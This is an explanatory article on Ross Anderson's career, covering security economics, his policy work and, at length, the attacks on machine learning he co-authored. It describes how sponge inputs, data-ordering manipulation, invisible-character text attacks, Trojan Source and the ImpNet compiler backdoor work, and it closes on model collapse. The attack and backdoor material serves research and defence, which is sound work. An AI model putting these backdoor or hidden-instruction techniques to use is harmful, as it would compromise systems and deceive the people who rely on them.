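# Ross Anderson on model collapse, machine learning security and AI regulation

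## Who Ross Anderson was and how he thought about security

Ross Anderson (1956–2024) was a British computer scientist who held chairs of security engineering at the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh. Security engineering means building systems that keep working despite malice, error and bad luck. Anderson learned it mostly from systems that had failed, and he traced their failures to procedures and incentives at least as often as to weak encryption. In his last years he turned to artificial intelligence. He helped develop a series of attacks on machine learning systems and co-wrote the paper that named model collapse, in which successive models get worse because they are trained on their predecessors' output. During the same period he argued against laws that would have software scan private messages.

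Anderson came to academic life late. After a Cambridge degree in mathematics and natural sciences, he worked in avionics, and from 1986 he looked after the security of cash machines and payments at Barclays Bank. He then worked for Standard Chartered in Hong Kong and for South Africa's electricity utility, where he helped design a prepayment meter that takes credit as a twenty-digit number. About a hundred million meters now use derivatives of that design, according to Stajano's Royal Society memoir, *Ross John Anderson* (2025). Anderson then returned to Cambridge for a doctorate under Roger Needham, a pioneer of the protocols that computers use to prove their identity to one another. He became a lecturer in 1995 and a full professor in 2003, and from 2021 he divided his time between Cambridge and Edinburgh, according to the Cambridge department's notice of his death (Beresford, 2024). He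 lectured at the University of Edinburgh until his last few days (*Ross J. Anderson 1956-2024*, 2024) and died on 28 March 2024, aged 67.

Anderson published his textbook *Security Engineering* in 2001, with new editions in 2008 and 2020. In Mori's interview *Professor Ross Anderson* (2024), recorded sixteen days before his death, he said he wrote it for research students and for the engineer in a cubicle who suddenly needs to know something about security. He posted shorter, quicker pieces on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog.

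A court case during Anderson's doctorate set the direction of his work. Two thousand bank customers sued thirteen banks over £2 million in cash-machine withdrawals that they said they had never made. The banks replied that their systems were secure. Anderson served as the customers' expert witness because he was almost the only person who understood the machines and was not paid by a bank. The banks persuaded the judge to split the action into individual small claims, and it collapsed. A court later jailed the man behind most of the frauds, who had cloned cards without breaking any codes. He had parked a furniture van opposite the cash machine, filmed people typing their PINs, and taken their full account numbers from discarded receipts. Anderson's first major paper, "Why Cryptosystems Fail" (1993), collected similar cases in which the cryptography worked but other parts of the system failed.

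### Security economics

Anderson's explanation of why the banks had left such an easy hole open grew into security economics, the study of how incentives, liability and market power determine whether systems are secure. He set it out in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), which one referee had rejected, saying that a paper without mathematics belonged at a management conference.

The opening example is card fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which hardly anyone could do. Banks there could refuse to pay when a thief emptied an account, so they had little reason to find out how the thief did it. They grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

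That last fact puzzled Anderson for years, since one would expect the banks that carried the risk to spend more. In 2000 the economist Hal Varian suggested that this was moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) recalls Varian's point that bad liability law had made the British banks lazy, which had led to an expensive wave of fraud. Talking to Mori, Anderson added another possible reason, which was that British banks had to be able to pretend they were doing everything they could, while American banks could spend where the risk was.

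This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, because the four countries differ in more than their burden of proof and the 2001 paper gives no fraud figures. But the burden certainly had consequences for individuals. John Munden, a police constable, complained to his bank about withdrawals he could not explain, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud. Anderson, as defence expert, demanded access to the bank's computers. The appeal judge ruled the computer evidence inadmissible, and Munden was acquitted in 1996, four years after the ordeal began. Stajano quotes the design rule Anderson drew from the case, that engineers who build a system that will supply evidence should assume a hostile expert will examine it in detail.

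In his 2001 paper, Anderson argued that we should expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. For example, the owner of a home computer might pay $100 for software that protects it, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon. Software vendors also fit this pattern, but they have a further reason to put off security. A program gains value as more people use it, and users find it costly to switch, so the first vendor to win a market tends to keep it. Vendors therefore benefit from shipping early, placing as few restrictions as possible on outside developers, and adding security later. Anderson considered this behaviour perfectly rational in such a market, while others blamed careless engineers.

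Buyers cannot easily correct the problem, because they cannot tell good security from bad. Anderson explained the effect with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars are left. Independent certification should help buyers, but under the scheme known as the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product, and so has a motive to look for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on half a dozen or so disputed cases and did not find the scheme satisfactory in any of them.

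Anderson also had a numerical argument for why attackers have the advantage. In his example, a product has a million bugs, and a tester needs on average a billion hours to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug in that time, since 1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year will find thousands, but probably not the one the attacker found. Anderson put the defender's chance of finding that bug within a year at 10 per cent, but his figures give about 1 per cent (10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000), which makes the defender's position worse. One way around this is to keep the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find its bugs. But a small, strict core makes applications harder to write, and platform vendors have an economic incentive to please application developers.

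Later work measured the costs of cybercrime. Anderson's 2012 history describes a study of the Rustock botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. Its operators made about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost roughly $1 billion worldwide, so Rustock cost everyone else about $100 for every dollar its operators made. Anderson and his co-authors concluded that governments should spend more on arresting the few gangs responsible. An earlier study for the European Union's network security agency recommended requiring companies to disclose security breaches, and the European Commission included the idea in its draft data protection law.

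### The Foundation for Information Policy Research

Who should bear a loss is a legal question, and Anderson already had experience of arguing about law and policy. Governments were trying to restrict strong encryption in the late 1990s, and in 1997 he contributed to a report by leading cryptographers on the risks of key escrow, under which a third party holds copies of people's encryption keys. The report went to the US Senate and the House of Commons as testimony. In 1998, with Needham and the privacy campaigner Caspar Bowden, he founded the Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British think tank that gave this kind of work a permanent base.

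FIPR commissions research on how information technology affects the public, briefs Parliament and officials, and takes its findings to the press. Under its *Aims & Purposes* (2000), sponsors have no influence over its policy. Much of its early work concerned the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, the law that governs surveillance and official access to records of who has contacted whom. Its members worried less about the stated purpose of such powers than about how they would eventually be used. According to net.wars (2008), Bowden told FIPR's tenth-anniversary conference that officials had used the Act to check whether families lived in a school's catchment area, and Anderson warned that the health service's database carried the same risks.

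The clearest case of FIPR's influence is its 2009 report *Database State*, which criticised several government IT systems as unsafe and illegal. According to EDRi's *FIPR* (2018), the Liberal Democrats adopted the report as policy, and the coalition carried out some of it after they entered government in 2010. Ministers scrapped ContactPoint, which would have shared every child's medical, school and other records among public sector workers. A second children's database was also scrapped after a formal review by Eileen Munro, a professor who sat on FIPR's advisory council. EDRi is a network to which FIPR belongs, so its account is a friendly one, and FIPR was only one of many opponents of identity cards, which the same government abandoned. FIPR seems to have had more influence over the children's databases, since it had first reported on them for the Information Commissioner in 2006. It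 counts one of its fights over medical privacy as a defeat. The University of Cambridge notice for its 25th anniversary event listed AI regulation among FIPR's concerns.

### Some machine learning terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in data, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an answer, such as the probability that the picture shows a dog. Engineers train the network rather than writing rules for it. They feed it examples, measure how wrong its answers are, and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

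The usual method is stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of examples in random order, works out which way each weight should move to reduce the error on that batch, moves it slightly, and goes on to the next batch. In symbols each step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_B(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $L_B$ for the error on batch $B$, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. "Stochastic" means random. The random order matters, because it makes each batch, on average, a fair sample of the whole.

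A generative model produces new data that resemble its training data. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, does this with text by repeatedly assigning probabilities to what might come next and picking a continuation.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model handles it wrongly. The attacker can find one with much the same arithmetic as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the error. Researchers have made small stickers that cause a car's vision system to read a 30 mph sign as 60 mph. Data poisoning damages a model by tampering with its training data. Spammers did this long before the current wave of AI by sending spam to accounts they controlled at the big webmail firms and marking it "not spam", which taught the filters to let it through. The sticker and spam examples come from Anderson's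 *Taking Stock* (2020), the chapter on machine learning and other frontier topics in the third edition of *Security Engineering*.

### Machine learning in the third edition

In that chapter Anderson distinguishes at least four kinds of attack. The first is poisoning, and his example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that kept learning from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it racist language, and Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Adversarial examples attack the finished model's integrity. An attacker can also attack confidentiality, by sending the model many queries and using the answers to build a cheap working copy, or by extracting sensitive records that it has memorised. The last kind is denial of service, in which the attacker picks inputs that take as long as possible to process. An image classifier might take 20 per cent longer to process a confusing picture, but language processing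 can be slowed by a factor of several hundred.

Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, because an attack developed on one model often works on another trained on similar data. Anderson connects this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design.

He advises treating the problem end to end. Web developers clean up the inputs to their services, hire people to attack those services, and maintain channels for reporting and patching faults. Builders of machine learning systems should do the same. A carmaker, for example, can make the vision system less sensitive, so that it is harder to fool, and also rely on radar and ultrasonic sensors. Or it can make the vision system fragile enough that other components detect an attack, and the car then switches to a cautious mode or stops.

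The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018, which Anderson discusses in the same chapter, shows why he cared about the whole system. The self-driving car's vision software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and never settled on "pedestrian" because she was not on a crossing. Automatic emergency braking might have saved her, but Uber had switched it off because of false alarms and was relying on a safety driver who was watching television. A better classifier would have helped, but so would automatic braking or an attentive driver. Anderson also saw the old question of liability returning. Car companies try to blame drivers for crashes, but the manufacturer has to pay once the computer is driving, so it matters a great deal who decides whether the driver or the computer was in control.

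He was sceptical of much of what firms sold as AI. Following the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, he argued that AI had made real progress on perception, such as recognising faces, and some on judgment, such as spotting hate speech, but none on predicting social outcomes, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. He called this a falsifiable claim and proposed to check it if a fourth edition came out in 2030. He also thought that machine learning was entrenching the big technology companies and shifting the balance from privacy towards surveillance. The chapter predates ChatGPT by two years, and its section on machine learning barely covers generative models.

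Its attitude carried over into his later work. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper about tampering with the order of training data, he wrote that systems with neural network components "are still computer systems", open to many well-known attacks. Cryptographers had learned repeatedly that an opponent who can influence your random numbers can break your system. Stochastic gradient descent also needs random numbers, but the people who used it had not asked who might control them. In his slides for *Security Engineering and Machine Learning* (2021), he complained that "real system engineers" had known for decades to design for the worst case, and that machine learning enthusiasts ignored this. In the abstract of another talk (Anderson, 2021), he called for a shift from designing "secure" classifiers to designing secure systems that have classifiers as components. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier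 took a similar view in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), where he warned that elaborate mathematical attacks make good academic papers, but attackers will probably get into most of these systems through ordinary insecure software.

In *Security engineering and machine learning*, a 2021 blog post, Anderson described adversarial examples as new attacks specific to deep neural networks, easy to find and present in practically every model. Engineers can patch an ordinary software bug, but he wrote in the third edition that the blind spots these attacks exploit are mathematically inevitable. He added in his slides that making a model robust against them damages its performance. This is an argument for putting defences around the model, but it also means the model itself will not become trustworthy in the way a well-tested program might.

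In March 2024 Mori asked Anderson what AI would do to cybersecurity over the next five years, and he answered mostly as an economist. His group had surveyed the costs of cybercrime in 2010 and again in 2017, and the pattern had hardly changed even though people had moved from laptops to phones and from their own servers to the cloud. He took this to mean that legal and economic conditions shape crime more than technology does, so he expected AI to serve attackers and defenders mainly as a productivity tool. But he thought some application of machine learning might change the environment as sharply as bitcoin had when it gave criminals a way to collect ransoms and ransomware took off. He expected that spotting such an application would be one of the big research problems of the years ahead.

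## Attacks on machine learning systems

Anderson's advice to build defences around a model came partly from experiments. From 2018 he co-wrote more than a dozen papers on attacking and defending machine learning, and younger colleagues led most of them. Ilia Shumailov, then at Cambridge, led the work on wasted energy and on the order of training data. Nicholas Boucher, whose doctoral research Anderson advised, led the work on text encoding, and Eleanor Clifford led the work on compilers. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto co-wrote the papers on all these topics except compilers.

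### Inputs that waste time and energy

Engineers usually tune hardware and software for the average input, but some inputs use far more resources than the average. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for such inputs. A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible, regardless of the answer it returns.

Language models are vulnerable because of how they divide up text. Software called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The sixteen letters of "Athazagoraphobia" make four tokens, but a single typing error turns them into seven. A translation model then produces its output one token at a time until it generates an end marker, and every step depends on the whole input and on the output so far. The cost grows as

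$$O(l_{in} \times e_{in} \times l_{out} \times e_{out})$$

where $l_{in}$ and $l_{out}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, and $e_{in}$ and $e_{out}$ are the sizes of the vectors that represent them. An attacker can drive up both token counts without making the text any longer.

Vision models give an attacker fewer ways to increase energy use, since they usually resize every image to a fixed shape. But their layers apply the function $\max(0, x)$, which produces many zeros, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge image produces fewer zeros, so these chips skip fewer multiplications and use more energy.

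The team tested attackers with three levels of access. Some knew the model's weights, some could only send queries and time the replies, and the weakest had neither kind of access and had to reuse sponges found on a different model. To find sponges for language models, the team used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sentences, keeps the tenth that take the most energy or time to process, splices and mutates them, and repeats.

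An attacker with access to the weights could use 15-character inputs to raise the energy used by English–German translators by a factor of about 28 to 31. For an English–French translator, the factor was only about 4. On language-understanding tasks, it ranged from 1.1 to 26.6. Random strings alone raised energy use by a factor of 13.5 on one of these tasks, so an attacker could do real damage without searching for inputs. Sponges made for one translator and used blindly on others took between 1.6 and 3.3 times as much time or energy as normal text.

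The team also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without any knowledge of its internals. Ordinary text took about 1 millisecond to translate. After some 200,000 paid queries, the team had found 50-character inputs that took up to 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long, and some replies were thousands of characters long. The team told Microsoft, and the two groups later had sponge examples added to a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by MITRE, an American research organisation.

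On seven image classifiers, by contrast, sponges raised energy use by only 1 to 3 per cent on a simulated chip, too little to measure reliably on a real graphics processor. Shumailov and colleagues warned that a sponge might slow a self-driving car's vision enough to cause a crash, but their own results offer little evidence for this and much stronger evidence that sponges threaten translation services.

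They propose a simple defence in which the operator measures how much time or energy normal inputs take and cuts off any input that goes well beyond that. Limiting the number of queries is not enough, because each query can use so much more. A cut-off also does not help a system that must answer in time, so its designers have to plan for the worst case and provide a safe fallback.

### Clean data in a harmful order

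Stochastic gradient descent relies on batches of training data arriving in random order. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) showed that someone who controls the order can damage a model without altering any examples.

The attacker needs access to part of the system that delivers the data, such as the operating system, the disk or the sampling software. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot see the model and knows nothing about the data beforehand. They leave the first epoch, or pass through the data, unchanged while training a small substitute model on the same batches. They then rank the examples by the substitute's error and deliver them in a chosen order, for example from easiest to hardest.

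The mathematics shows why this can work. With $w$ for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $L_j$ for the error on batch $j$, the weights after $N$ steps are

$$w_{N+1} = w_1 - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L_j(w_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} \nabla\nabla L_j(w_1)\,\nabla L_k(w_1) + O(N^3\eta^3)$$

The order of the batches affects the double sum but not the first sum, because the double sum pairs each batch with the batches before it. Random ordering keeps this term from consistently pushing the model in a bad direction, and the attacker removes that protection by choosing the order.

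The team tried two versions on two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and a set of news stories (AG News). One version kept each batch intact and changed only the sequence of batches. The other regrouped the examples, so that a batch might contain only easy ones. These are the best test accuracies that the models reached:

| Data and model | Normal training | Batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
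|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| AG News, small text classifier | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

The image models reached even these low scores in the first epoch, before the attack began. Regrouping then reduced their accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Reordering intact batches was much weaker than the table suggests. It had no effect on the news classifier, and the drops in accuracy on images depended on reusing the batches from the first epoch. When the attacker drew fresh random batches each epoch and reordered only those, accuracy never dropped by more than about 3 points.

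A short attack could do lasting damage. The team interfered with only the tenth epoch and trained normally afterwards. In the worst case, the model had still not recovered more than 90 epochs later, and one attack left it 3 per cent worse at epoch 100.

The same access can plant a backdoor. The attacker works out how a batch of poisoned images would change the weights, then searches the genuine data for a batch that would change them in nearly the same way. That means looking for clean examples $X$ that minimise

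$$\left\| \nabla L(\hat{X}) - \nabla L(X) \right\|$$

where $\hat{X}$ is the poisoned batch, which the model never sees. Picking the best of 300 random batches worked well enough. With ordinary data poisoning, a trigger pattern sent over 99 per cent of images to the attacker's chosen class. Using only clean data, the attack managed 91 per cent with access to the model and 68 per cent without it, at the best batch size for each. The results varied a lot, and this trigger was a conspicuous flag-like pattern. A trigger made of white lines reached at most 34 per cent, against about 10 per cent for chance.

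On Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson explained the danger with a credit-scoring model. A company assembles financial data that fairly represent the whole population, but begins training with ten rich men and ten poor women. The model forms an early association between sex and credit, and an auditor who checks the dataset finds nothing wrong with it. The example illustrates why auditing data is not enough, but the paper contains no such experiment. Its attacks began after the first epoch, and a model disturbed at epoch 10 had mostly recovered by epoch 100. It is therefore unclear whether twenty unrepresentative customers at the start would leave a lasting bias.

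Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers should be able to show where their randomness came from. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), Pranav Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson tampered with the random numbers used in randomised smoothing, a method that certifies a model's robustness by testing it on many noisy copies of an input. The tampering produced false certificates, and the randomness tests that the US standards agency NIST recommends did not detect it. The researchers asked NIST to revise its guidelines with machine learning in mind.

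### Text that looks normal to people

Computers store each character as a number, usually under the Unicode standard. People see the shapes that software draws from those numbers, while a language model receives the numbers. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used this difference to write text that looks unchanged to a reader but causes errors in a model's output.

They changed the text in four ways. They inserted invisible characters, and swapped letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". They used control codes meant for mixing English with Arabic or Hebrew to display text in a different order from the one in the file. They also added characters followed by a code that deletes them from view. A model's tokeniser often fails to recognise the result, so it breaks a familiar word into odd pieces or replaces it with a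 marker for "unknown".

The attacker needs only to send text and see the output. The team tested eight systems from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face (five open-source models and three commercial services) on tasks that included translation, toxicity detection and sentiment analysis. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. A single change could noticeably reduce performance, and three could make most models useless. In one example, a toxicity filter's score for an insult fell from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent. With five changes, the attacker could force a chosen answer up to 80 per cent of the time on a task with three possible answers. Hiding the model's confidence scores barely reduced this success rate.

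Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity filter or on two other models, probably because their tokenisers ignored them. Deletion codes are awkward to use, since most programs do not copy deleted text to the clipboard. The team tested the translators on only 20 sentences and Google's toxicity filter on only 50, because the commercial services charge for use.

Spammers had already used invisible characters for years, and *Fall of Giants* (2021) described their use against commercial text services two months before Boucher and colleagues published. Boucher's team, from Cambridge and Toronto, added the other kinds of change, an automatic search for the most harmful ones, and tests across many tasks. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied the team's method to automatic fact-checking, where it often hid the names and verbs a claim depended on.

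The most general defence that Boucher and colleagues tested was to draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR). On their translation model this stopped every attack except some that used lookalike letters, but it lowered translation quality on normal text by 6.2 per cent. Stripping out invisible characters and control codes takes less computation, where an application does not need them. In *When Vision Fails* (2023), Boucher and colleagues added accents and similar small visible marks to text, which fooled OCR and vision transformers (models that read text as an image) but left the text understandable to people.

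### How suppliers responded

The same tricks work on source code. In an attack called Trojan Source, Boucher and Anderson used text-direction codes to make a program look harmless to a human reviewer while the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, built a different program. Boucher (2024) demonstrated the attack in twelve languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust, in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*.

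Before publishing, the team reported the language-model attack to four suppliers of large language-processing systems and Trojan Source to nineteen suppliers of software tools. Anderson called this a large natural experiment. Most of the affected software teams acted, though some needed prodding. Coordinated disclosure over 99 days led to patches for dozens of compilers, editors and code repositories. Of the four suppliers of language-processing systems, only Google had acted by the time Boucher and Anderson gave a talk about it in 2022. Microsoft began work on a fix later.

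Anderson suggested three possible reasons. Data scientists may have a different culture from programmers who write in C. Rebuilding, testing and releasing a large model costs more and takes longer than patching a compiler. The press also takes less interest in attacks on machine learning. He wondered whether machine learning components would become the weakest link in critical systems if they are harder to maintain than other software.

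Four suppliers are too few to tell these explanations apart, and Trojan Source may have looked more urgent because one malicious change to shared code can reach many products. The expense of retraining is also a weaker explanation than it seems, because a supplier can filter control codes without changing the model. Anderson's work on economics offers another explanation, which is that when a toxicity filter misses an insult, most of the harm falls on the person insulted rather than the supplier.

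A later study gives some support to the idea of a cultural difference, though it concerns researchers rather than suppliers. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36 per cent of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on language-model security had no usable public code. Security researchers normally expect such code because, without it, defenders must rebuild an attack before they can test against it.

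### A backdoor in the compiler

Security engineers had worried about compilers since 1984, when the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a malicious compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean. Machine learning also uses compilers, which turn a trained model into code that runs efficiently on a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) applied Thompson's idea to these compilers.

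The attacker must control the compiler or part of it. They might distribute a model that is already compiled, supply a compiler whose source nobody has checked, or contribute code for a new type of chip to an open project. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a small trigger detector beside the original model. If the detector outputs $Q = 1$ when the trigger is present and $Q = 0$ otherwise, the compiled program calculates

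$$y = (1 - Q)\,f(x) + Q\,m$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's normal answer and $m$ is the attacker's. The training data, the architecture and the weights all remain clean.

The trigger is a pattern of repetition. It can be the spacing between occurrences of a common word in text, or a patch of pixels in an image that differ from their surroundings by the smallest possible amount. The image trigger has $10 \times 10 \times 3 = 300$ bits, far too many for a defender to guess. The text trigger has about 22 bits, which a determined search could uncover, but the team found no instance of it in Wikipedia.

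ImpNet worked every time on the image and text models that the team tested, with no loss of accuracy on normal inputs. The backdoor is this reliable because it is a few lines of ordinary logic and does not have to be learned. In a compiled language model, the attack added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. Clifford and colleagues judged that an inspector could find the backdoor if they knew exactly what to look for, but not in general.

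Most existing defences examine the data or the weights, so they miss a backdoor inserted during compilation. Running the model a second time with a little noise added to the input could expose the trigger, but this would double the computation, and the attacker could then design a trigger that withstands the noise. A careful manual review of the compiler's source code would work only if the backdoor were in that code. Clifford and colleagues advised users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they cannot verify, and accepted that this might make systems slower.

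Anderson concluded that users need to know where the model, the compiler, the data and even the order of the data came from. As one practical step, Boucher's thesis offers a tool that makes a compiler embed in the finished program a compact fingerprint of every source file, averaging 2.1 bytes per file, so that anyone can later check whether the program contains a file known to be bad. The tool helps most when the compiler is trustworthy, since a malicious one could presumably write a false record.

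### Other attacks and defences

The group attacked many other kinds of system. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used hidden text encodings to manipulate the results of Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. "Markpainting" (2021) used an attack for protection, altering images so that software which tries to paint over a watermark reveals a mark instead. Zhao led work on black-box attacks against reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, and on "Nudge Attacks", which move a few points in the three-dimensional scans that some robots and cars use. *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023) described attacks that people can make by drawing a few straight lines with a marker pen.

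The defences mostly tried to detect attacks. "The Taboo Trap" (2018) trained a network to avoid certain internal behaviour on normal inputs, so that an adversarial example could be detected if it broke this rule. A later version guaranteed detection for sufficiently small alterations. "Sitatapatra" (2019) gave each copy of a model something like a secret key, to stop an attack on one copy from working on the others. This was needed because Zhao and colleagues had found, in "To compress or not to compress" (2018), that adversarial examples usually carry over between a model and its compressed versions.

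### What persists in current systems

Sponge attacks are now a research field of their own. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack to training time and showed that an attacker who controls a few updates can increase the finished model's energy use and latency on every input. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) achieved effects on vision models similar to those of the original attacks with a fraction of the computation. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) treats the Cambridge and Toronto paper as the founding work, and *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends the idea to spiking networks, which save energy by computing with brief pulses.

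Chatbots still write one token at a time, so the original mechanism applies to them. Many providers now cap the length of answers and charge by the token, which protects them much as the proposed cut-off would. But a company that builds a free service on someone else's model still pays for the tokens an attacker wastes. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, give the attacker more chances to waste tokens.

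Hidden backdoors look harder to rule out than they did in 2022. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended earlier theory to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) then proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a large class of networks. The backdoored model is statistically almost identical to an honestly trained one, even for someone who holds all the weights. Unlike ImpNet, this backdoor is in the weights, yet inspecting them does not reveal it. The result is a theorem, not an attack on a deployed product, but it strengthens Anderson's case for knowing who trained a model and how.

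Hidden characters now pose a somewhat different problem. Many current language models break an unfamiliar character into bytes instead of replacing it with "unknown", so they may be able to read text that a person cannot see. That text could contain instructions to an agent. Data ordering is the least certain of the four attacks. The experiments used small models that passed over their data many times, while a large language model sees much of its training text only once or a few times. An attacker could not watch a full pass and then rearrange the next one, and would need another way to predict which order does harm.

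Shumailov has since applied the idea of defending the whole system to agents. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues surrounded the language model with conventional software rather than trying to make the model itself resist malicious instructions. The software fixes the plan from the user's request alone, so a web page or email the agent reads later cannot change which steps it takes.

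## What happens when models train on generated data

Training data can go bad even when no attacker poisons it. Developers collect much of their text from the web, where people now publish a lot of model-written text, so each new model learns partly from the output of earlier ones. In *The Curse of Recursion*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) argued that this loop makes successive models worse, an effect they named model collapse. The same six researchers revised the paper for *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

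Ilia Shumailov and Zakhar Shumaylov, not Anderson, proposed the idea and led the research and the mathematics. Shumailov and Yiren Zhao developed the language-model experiments, while Anderson, Nicolas Papernot and Yarin Gal supervised. *Nature* published the paper in July 2024, four months after Anderson died, and his co-authors dedicated it to his memory. The first version of the preprint called the effect "model dementia". A colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected, so the team changed the name, and Google's chatbot Bard suggested the preprint's eventual title.

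### How rare data disappear

The main cause is sampling. Suppose that one item makes up 1 in 1,000 of the original data, and that a model learns this frequency perfectly and then generates 1,000 new items. The chance that the rare item is missing from the new sample is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model trains only on that sample, neither it nor any later model can recover the item without the original data. An item that survives faces the same risk again in the next generation. In this simple model, an item with an initial share of $q$ eventually disappears with probability $1-q$, which is 99.9 per cent here. In the other 0.1 per cent of cases it becomes the only item left, because the process stops only when a single item remains.

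The researchers call the loss of these rare cases, or tails, early model collapse. In late model collapse, a model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Errors can come from sampling, from a model that is too simple for its data (as when a single bell curve has to describe two separate clusters), and from the training method.

The *Nature* paper's main theorem concerns the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. At each generation, someone estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of samples, then draws the same number of new samples from a Gaussian with those values. If $\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ are the mean and variance at generation $n$, and $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the original distribution, then

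$$\Sigma_n \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[W_2^2\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_n,\Sigma_n),\,\mathcal{D}_0\big)\right] \to \infty$$

where $W_2$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions. The variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, and the average squared distance from the original grows without limit.

That distance grows because the mean drifts. If the original data have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $M$ samples typically misses the true mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. The next generation starts from the wrong mean and adds its own error, so the average squared drift after $n$ generations is $\sigma^2 n/M$. With 1,000 samples per generation, the typical drift is a tenth of $\sigma$ after ten generations and equals $\sigma$ after 1,000.

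Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that in any single run the mean settles on some constant as the variance vanishes. The distance the mean wanders, averaged over all runs, still grows because in a few runs the variance becomes very large before it shrinks.

The team found similar damage in small models trained from scratch. A model fitted to two clusters of points matched them well at first, but it lost their shape within 50 generations and had shrunk almost to a single point by generation 2,000. After 20 generations, an image model trained on handwritten digits produced pictures that looked like a mixture of all the digits.

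### The language experiment

For language, the team used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They measured the results by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered mean perplexity from 115 to 34, which means the fine-tuned model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

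The model then read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens. This produced a generated dataset as large as the original, which the team used to fine-tune the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times. Perplexity on real text clearly rose when they kept none of the original data, but the models got only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10 per cent of it at each generation.

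Some of the output was terrible. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The team suspected that repetition explained the result, so they penalised repeated phrases, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

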